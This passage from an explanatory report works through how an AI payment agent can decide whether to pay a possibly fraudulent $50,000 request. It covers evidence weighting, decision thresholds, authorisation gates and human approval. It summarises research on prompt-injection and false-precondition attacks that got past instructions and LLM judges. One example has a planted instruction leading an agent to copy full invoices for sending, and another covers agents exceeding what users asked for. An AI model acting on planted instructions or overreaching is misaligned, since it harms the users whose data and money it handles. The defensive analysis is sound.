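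On real scientific claims, however, merging lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points relative to labels alone. This figure is inferred from the paper's comparisons of each method with a specially trained agent. Each claim had only one source document, so the agent had no need to count sources. The reason for the loss isn't clear, so a company should test merging on its own documents before relying on it.

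Discounting keeps every report but gives the group less weight. When Bara's formula allowed for the shared memo, its 95% ranges contained the true value 85% to 94% of the time. For the formula that ignored the memo, that rate fell as low as 26%. When Bara's formula also allowed for mistakes that the model repeated from one reading to the next, the rate was 94% to 95%.

Discounting doesn't reject true claims by itself, and it did no harm when the 16 reports came from 16 memos. The risk is that reports are grouped wrongly. If somebody labelled 16 independent reports as readings of one memo, the correlation of 0.81 would make them count as about 1.2 reports, and the agent might hold up a payment that it had good evidence for.

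Bara estimated the correlation from 100 invented companies whose true revenue was known, but a payments department may have only a few confirmed frauds to estimate it from.

### Grading everyone who handled a claim

A claim can also change on its way to the agent. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) adapts a method that Muslim scholars developed for judging sayings attributed to the Prophet Muhammad. The scholars recorded everyone who had passed on a saying, graded each person's reliability, and gave the chain the grade of its weakest member. Raja applies the same rule to the programs and models that extract, summarise and combine information. A separate check compares the claim with information the system already holds.

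In such a chain, a supplier's account number might pass from a scanned invoice through text extraction and a summary to the payment agent. If the text extraction received a poor grade, the account number could not be graded any higher, however capable the later models were.

Raja tested the method on 20,000 claims from physics textbooks, after simulated programs had corrupted about 16% of them. The system let through no corrupted claims, but it let through only 4.8% of all claims, or 10% at its most permissive setting. It therefore held back roughly nine in ten of the sound claims, mainly because the program for checking content couldn't evaluate most ordinary sentences.

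The grades also left out the least reliable program, which corrupted 18% of the claims it handled, because too few of its claims were in the sample used for grading. A company that adopted the method would have to treat any ungraded program as a risk.

Raja's method can give a weak chain a higher grade if independent chains report the same claim. The software checks that the chains don't share a handler, a model family or an original source. Raja acknowledges that two chains could pass this check and still repeat the same mistake.

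### Copies of recordings

These experiments all used text, so they don't show how a model would count ten reposts of one video or three recordings of one phone call.

Comparing transcripts would be a poor substitute for such a test. If two people independently film the same speech, their transcripts should be almost identical, so text matching would count two genuine recordings as one. Signatures from two cameras would help show that the recordings were separate.

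## Deciding whether to act

Whether to act on a request depends on how likely it is to be genuine and how much harm a wrong payment or a delay would do.

### The odds at which to pay

Suppose the payment agent can either send the $50,000 now or hold it until a signed letter from the supplier settles the matter. If the request is fake, paying now loses $50,000 and waiting costs nothing. If it is genuine, paying now costs nothing and waiting costs the company $500 in late fees and goodwill. Let p be the probability that the request is genuine. Paying now has the lower expected cost when:

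(1 − p) × $50,000 < p × $500

Dividing both sides by (1 − p) × $500 turns this into odds:

p ÷ (1 − p) > $50,000 ÷ $500 = 100

The agent should therefore pay only if the odds that the request is genuine are better than 100 to 1. In general, it should act when these odds exceed the loss from a wrong action divided by the loss from waiting.

Three confirmations gave odds of 395:1 if an attacker controlled all three checks in 1% of fake cases, and 80:1 if in 5%. At 395:1, paying now has an expected cost of $126 and waiting $499, so the agent pays. At 80:1, the expected costs are $617 and $494, so it waits. The company only needs to know whether attackers control all three checks in more or less than about 4% of fake cases, the point where the odds are 100:1 and the two expected costs are equal.

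*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) derives nearly the same rule for an agent that can hand a decision to a person. It counts the cost of handing over whether or not the agent would have been right, which gives a minimum probability of being right of 1 − (cost of handing over ÷ cost of an error). With the same amounts, that minimum is 99%, or odds of 99:1.

The agent should estimate the cost of waiting from the company's own contracts and records. A caller who convinces the agent that a delay would cost $5,000 lowers the threshold to 10:1 without making his request any more credible.

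### Holds, part payments and recovery

The threshold for paying rises when waiting costs less. If the company can cut the cost of waiting to $100 by giving the supplier a firm payment date, the agent should hold the money unless the odds exceed 500:1, so it would wait even at 395:1.

The agent could also send $5,000 now and the rest after the letter arrives. Suppose this reduces the cost of the delay to a genuine supplier from $500 to $100. The table shows the expected cost of each choice.

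| Odds that the request is genuine | Pay $50,000 now | Pay $5,000 now, the rest later | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4:1 | $10,000 | $1,080 | $400 |
| 80:1 | $617 | $160 | $494 |
| 395:1 | $126 | $112 | $499 |
| 1,000:1 | $50 | $105 | $500 |

The part payment is the cheapest choice when the odds are between 12.5:1 and 450:1. It doesn't verify the account, because a thief would also confirm that the $5,000 had arrived. The company also has to limit the total it sends to an unconfirmed account, or a fraudster could request $5,000 ten times.

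A payment that the company can reverse puts less money at risk. According to *Domestic Financial Fraud Kill Chain (D-FFKC) Process*, from the FBI's internet crime centre (IC3), banks froze $507 million of the $833 million lost in 3,574 incidents in 2025, or 61%. A company that expected to recover 61% of a wrong payment would put its loss at $19,500 and its threshold at 39:1, so it would pay at 80:1. But the figure covers only reported domestic transfers that met the centre's criteria, and victims may not get back all the money that banks freeze. At 80:1, an expected recovery of just over 20% is enough to change the decision, so a company that overestimates recovery could lose money by paying when it should not.

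Banks also face legal limits on delaying customers' payments. Under the FCA's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024), British payment firms may delay an outgoing payment for up to four business days if they have reasonable grounds to suspect that someone other than the payer is acting dishonestly. The suspicion must have an objective factual basis, so an unusual payment is a reason to investigate but not enough by itself to justify a delay. The firm must cover any interest and charges the customer incurs because of the delay, but not wider losses such as a missed investment, so a bank that counted only its own costs would underestimate the total cost of waiting.

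### When another check is worth buying

Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, apply a standard idea from decision theory to agents that can ask questions. A question is worth asking if the answer is expected to improve the decision by more than the question costs. For a payment, this becomes:

value of a check = expected cost of the best choice now − expected cost of the best choice after the result

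Suppose the odds are 80:1 and the supplier's bank can say who owns the account. As before, it confirms every genuine request and 5% of fakes, independently of the earlier checks. Without this check, the best choice is to wait, at a cost of $494. With it, the agent pays if the bank confirms and refuses otherwise, so the only remaining cost comes from fakes that pass:

1/81 × 5% × $50,000 = $31

The check is therefore worth up to $463. At 395:1, it is worth about $120, while a fourth confirmation through the supplier's own systems, which the attacker may already control, would be worth only about $1.50.

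The same bank check is worth nothing at the original odds of 4:1, because a confirmation would raise the odds only to 80:1, still below the threshold, and the agent would wait either way. Two independent checks together would be worth $375, because they could raise the odds to 1,600:1. An agent that valued its checks one at a time would never run the first one. Dong and colleagues' method can make this mistake because it looks only one question ahead. A company should therefore also work out the value of checks in combination.

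In experiments, the method did at least as well as the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 combinations of task and question cost. The tasks included guessing games, medical diagnosis and booking flights, and nobody was trying to deceive the agent. The models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, estimated the probabilities themselves, but a payments department would do better to use measured error rates.

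### Why a program should apply the threshold

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested whether models apply sensible thresholds on their own. They gave eight models decisions such as whether a lender would approve a loan, along with the likely accuracy of a prediction. They estimated the accuracy at which each model would hand over half its decisions. This ranged from 53% for GPT-5-mini to over 100% for two models, so those two would hand over most decisions even if their predictions were certain to be right. Neither a model's size nor its family predicted its threshold.

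The models were also overconfident in 66% of 304 combinations of model and condition. Small errors in confidence matter a great deal when the threshold is 99%. If an agent believes a request is 99% likely to be genuine but the true figure is 98%, the odds that it is genuine are only 49:1, and the expected loss from paying is $1,000, about twice the cost of waiting.

Instructions helped some models. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini that an error was four times as bad as handing over, and let it reason for longer, it made the right choice 87% of the time, up from 65%. Training another model to work through the calculation raised its score to almost 100%, but only when it was given the accuracy figure. Without that figure, it made one up and scored about 84%. If somebody has to supply the figure anyway, a simple program can compare it with the threshold for acting.

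### How evidence-carrying agents work

In the evidence-carrying agents that Zhang and colleagues proposed in May 2026, a model can suggest an action but not authorise it. Each kind of action has a fixed list of facts that must be true before it can go ahead. To send an email, for example, the system must establish that the recipient is trusted, that the user wanted the content sent and that the attachment is allowed.

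Separate programs called verifiers examine the original material and issue certificates. Each certificate records the type of fact, its value, where it appeared on the page, its source, which verifier checked it, the verifier's confidence, the time, and a trust label. The label matters because a verifier can correctly read text from an unreliable source. For example, a verifier might certify with 93% confidence that an invoice contains the words "Pay Vendor A", but label them as untrusted content. The certificate would confirm only that the words are on the invoice, not that anyone should pay Vendor A.

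An authorisation gate, a fixed program outside the model, then compares the certificates with the list. The model's own statements never count as certificates. The gate allows the action if every fact has a certificate of the right type with enough confidence and trust. If evidence is incomplete but the action is reversible, it asks the user. It blocks the action if the evidence contradicts it or a required source is missing.

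Zhang and colleagues wrote lists for five actions: clicking, typing, opening a web address, sending, and extracting data. A list for the $50,000 payment might look like this.

| Fact | Acceptable certificate | What the gate ignores |
|---|---|---|
| The company owes $50,000 | Its purchase and delivery records | The total on the invoice |
| The supplier owns the new account | The bank's record of the account holder | The caller's statement |
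| Somebody entitled to change the account requested it | A call to the number on file, or a signature with a registered key | A familiar voice |
| The money will go to that account | A program's comparison of the two numbers | The model's summary |

The company can calculate the odds beforehand, when it decides which certificates are strong enough for a payment of a given size, so the gate doesn't have to do so during the call.

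### How often the gate can be wrong

Zhang and colleagues give an upper limit on how often an unsupported claim could lead the gate to allow an action it should have stopped:

chance of wrongly allowing ≤ chance that the list omits a necessary fact + chance that something bypasses the gate + sum of the chances of falsely certifying each unsupported fact

The limit holds because a bad action can get through only if at least one of those failures happens, and the chance of that can't exceed the sum of their separate chances.

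For example, suppose the list omits a necessary fact for 0.5% of fake requests, a software fault lets 0.1% bypass the gate, and each fake depends on two false facts, each of which verifiers wrongly certify 1% of the time. At most 0.5% + 0.1% + 1% + 1% = 2.6% of fakes would pass. If every genuine request passes too, the odds rise from 4:1 to at least about 154:1, and the agent can pay. If the list omits a fact for 3% of fakes, the limit rises to 5.1%, which guarantees odds of only 78:1. The true odds are probably better, because the formula adds the two 1% chances, whereas a fake with two false facts needs both to be wrongly certified.

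Several verifiers can check the same fact. Where the source matters, the gate accepts the fact only if at least one verifier marks the source as trusted and none marks it as untrusted. If the verifiers' errors are independent, the chance of a false certificate is at most the product of their error rates.

Zhang and colleagues require only that each pair of verifiers be independent. That is enough for two verifiers, but three or more have to be jointly independent, as in the earlier example of the two coins. A verifier that finds nothing to report doesn't lower the error rate, so if only one of three issues a certificate, the error rate is that verifier's own.

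### What the tests found

In the tests, telling the agent to be careful still let through 51% of attacks that gave it a command and 85.7% of those that relied on a false precondition. Using GPT-5.4 as a safety judge wasn't much better. Five versions of the judge let through 79% to 99% of unsafe actions, and with the version that caught the most, the agent completed only 71% of legitimate tasks.

In a test of 200 tasks involving web pages, screens and documents, the full system completed all 60 legitimate tasks and let through none of the 140 unsafe actions. Its gate compared three sources of evidence: the page's underlying code, the text visible in a screenshot, and the description that browsers provide for screen readers. When the gate used only one of these sources, 40% of the false-precondition attacks got through.

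The last column below shows the odds that the $50,000 request is genuine if fakes passed at these rates and every genuine request passed.

| Defence | Unsafe actions let through | Odds after a pass |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions alone, against false preconditions | 85.7% | 4.7:1 |
| GPT-5.4 as judge | 79–99% | 4:1 to 5:1 |
| One verifier, against false preconditions | 40% | 10:1 |
| Full system | 0 of 140 | At least 150:1 |

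The last row uses 2.67%, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the true rate. But only 70 of the 140 unsafe tasks involved false preconditions, and 0 out of 70 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 5.2%, which would give a ratio of only 77:1. The sample is therefore too small for even a perfect score to justify a $50,000 payment on its own.

The researchers also attacked the verifiers. Before they made four fixes, 15% of 1,500 attempts got past the gate, and afterwards none of 1,700 did. Removing only the fix that detects lookalike letters in pictures let every attack of that kind through again. When the researchers attacked two unprotected verifiers together, all 100 attempts succeeded, so consulting several sources gave no protection when the attacker could deceive each of them.

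The largest test, with 7,488 tasks, also recorded no unsafe actions, but it assumed that every certificate was correct. It shows that the gate follows its rules, but not that the verifiers would issue the right certificates. None of the tests used phone calls or video. A spoof detector could serve as a verifier for a call, but its certificates would be weak because of its error rate on voice clones from unfamiliar software, so a payment gate should rely mainly on records and call-backs.

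The judges might also have done better with a different set-up. In one, GPT-5.4 blocked all 40 ordinary unsafe actions, though it allowed 7 of 30 designed to exploit its reasoning about trust. Newer models may do better still. The stronger argument for a gate is that a company can measure each part of it separately.

Like the *Aegis* tests of phone agents, *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (2026) supports putting the check outside the model. It added a single rule that blocked any change to records until the agent had verified the user. With the rule, none of 467 changes happened before verification, compared with 4.3% without it, and the agent completed about as many tasks. The rule enforces only the order of the steps, so a thief with valid credentials could still satisfy it.

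Certificates also have to apply to the action the agent actually takes. *LEANGUARD* (2026) describes a system that ties a user's confirmation to one exact proposal and one version of the records, and accepts each confirmation only once. The system also logs each action before carrying it out, so that the agent can't repeat a payment while the result of the first attempt is unknown.

The list of necessary facts may be the hardest part to get right. When Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 to write lists for 12 new tools, it produced 46% of the required facts under strict matching and 88% under looser matching. Attack tests and an expert's review filled the gaps, and the review took less than a minute per tool. A company's payment rules may take longer. If the company's list left out who may change an account, a request from a former bookkeeper could pass every remaining check.

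### Refusing genuine evidence

Cautious checks also stop honest people. In a browser test, Zhang and colleagues' system sent 5 of 35 legitimate actions to the user for confirmation because it couldn't verify the web addresses. In another comparison, automatic reading of the evidence changed 117 decisions from "allow" to "block" and none from "block" to "allow". New and small suppliers, who have fewer records to check, would probably face more of these delays.

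Whether the delays are worth it depends on how common fraud is. Suppose one in five requests is fake. In every 1,000 requests, delaying a seventh of the 800 genuine ones costs about $57,000, while the 200 fakes put $10 million at risk. If only one request in 10,000 is fake, delaying a seventh of the genuine ones costs about $714,000 for every $50,000 at risk. At that rate of fraud, the agent should pay unless something specific makes a request suspicious.

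More suspicion doesn't necessarily improve judgement. In *Eroding Trust in Real Speech*, people recognised 71.2% of fake recordings in 2026, almost the same as in 2021 (72.9%), even though they had become more likely to call genuine speech fake. An agent that set a stricter threshold for accepting calls as genuine, without better evidence, would similarly reject more honest callers.

### When a doubtful picture is enough

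After a small earthquake in north-west England in December 2025, a picture that appeared to show serious damage to a railway bridge in Lancaster spread on social media. 1News' *Trains cancelled over AI-manipulated photo of damaged UK bridge* (2025) reports that Network Rail, which runs the tracks, stopped trains across the bridge for about an hour and a half while it inspected it for safety. This disrupted 32 services. The bridge was undamaged, and the picture was apparently AI-generated.

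Stopping the trains can still have been the right decision. Suppose, with invented figures, that a needless stop costs £50,000 and letting trains run onto a broken bridge would cost £50 million. The action is now the stop, and waiting means letting trains run during the checks. The same rule gives:

£50,000 ÷ £50,000,000 = 0.001

Network Rail should therefore stop the trains if the odds that the damage is real are better than 1:1,000. An unconfirmed picture just after an earthquake could easily meet that standard, although it would be far too weak to justify demolishing the bridge.

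The transport minister Lord Hendy gave a similar justification in *Railways* (2025), a written answer to Parliament. He said Network Rail treated the picture like any unconfirmed report from the public. Its procedures are to warn or stop trains and send staff to inspect while it checks drivers' reports, cameras and sensors. Network Rail didn't need to establish whether the picture was synthetic before deciding to act.

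The disruption was still harmful, and OECD's *AI-Generated Fake Bridge Collapse Image Disrupts UK Rail Services* (2025) lists it as an AI incident. If hoaxes became so common that only one alarm in 5,000 was real, stopping trains for every alarm would cost £250 million for each £50 million accident prevented. Faster checks would help more than ignoring the pictures. If a camera could show whether a bridge was intact in 5 minutes instead of 90, and costs fell in proportion, a stop would cost about £2,800 and be worthwhile even if only about one alarm in 18,000 was real.

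A payment agent faces a similar choice if a caller says criminals have hacked a supplier's email. The call may be fake, but it is enough to justify freezing changes to the supplier's bank details for a day. Since a prankster could keep requesting freezes to stop the supplier from being paid, the freeze should end automatically unless separate evidence supports the caller's claim.

### Handing the case to a person

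When an agent asks a person to help decide whether to act, that person may know no more than the agent about whether the material is real. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a study in which people mistook voice clones for the real speaker 80% of the time. *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026) reviews evidence that people also overestimate their ability to spot fakes. Most of that research uses short, neutral clips, so it doesn't show how people judge an urgent call from someone claiming to be their boss.

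*Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic* suggests that people may be better at detecting clones of voices they know well. This is a reason for an agent to pass a doubtful call to the employee who normally deals with the supplier. But the chairman of Fideuram believed a call in which fraudsters had cloned the voice of a lawyer he knew.

What the person sees when asked to approve an action makes a large difference. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's actions. In one example, a user wants an auditor to receive only the totals from some invoices. A planted instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoices into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so sending the file seems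 harmless.

The volunteers approved 55% of unsafe requests with an ordinary prompt and 32.5% with a full log of what the agent had done. With a screen that repeated the user's original restriction and stated the consequence in one sentence, they approved 24.2%, although the difference from the log could be due to chance. Approval of legitimate requests fell from 91.7% with the ordinary prompt to 85.8% with the best screen.

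An approval therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 1.7 with the ordinary prompt and 3.5 with the best screen. If those rates applied to the $50,000 request, an approval would raise the odds from 4:1 to about 7:1 or 14:1. The agent would still have to wait, so asking for approval would not have helped. Trained accountants might do better than volunteers, but they would have to do much better to reach 100:1 from the screen alone.

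Another problem with frequent approval requests is that users may approve actions that go beyond what they asked for. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day. One group wrote its own rules in advance and chose "ask me" for 114 of 140 rules. In that group, the agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond what the users had requested, and the users had personally approved 133 of them. People who had to approve every action blocked more of these actions.

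Some users stop reading the prompts. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that inadequate user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, often to escape hundreds of prompts. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that prompts should show whether an action can be undone, which would help people focus on irreversible actions.

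A person is most useful for getting new evidence. An employee can visit the supplier, find an old contract or notice that the company never ordered the goods. The agent should therefore tell the employee which fact is missing, such as who owns the account, and provide contact details from the company's own records. The gate should hold the action until it receives a certificate of that fact.

### What happens to the $50,000

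After the supplier's call, the odds that the request is genuine are 4:1, so the agent doesn't pay. It records the new account as pending, which it can easily undo, and phones the supplier on the number on file. If the supplier confirms, the odds rise to 80:1, or to 41:1 assuming attackers control the supplier's phones in 5% of fake cases. Both are too low for the agent to make the full payment.

The agent then asks the bank who owns the account. If the bank names the supplier, the odds reach 1,600:1, or 820:1 with the weaker phone check. Both are well above 100:1, so the gate releases the $50,000 if the company's records show that it owes the money.

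If the bank can't answer that day, the company could let the gate release $5,000 based on the call-back and hold the rest. If the bank names a different owner, the gate blocks the payment and the company uses the number on file to warn the supplier that somebody may be impersonating it.
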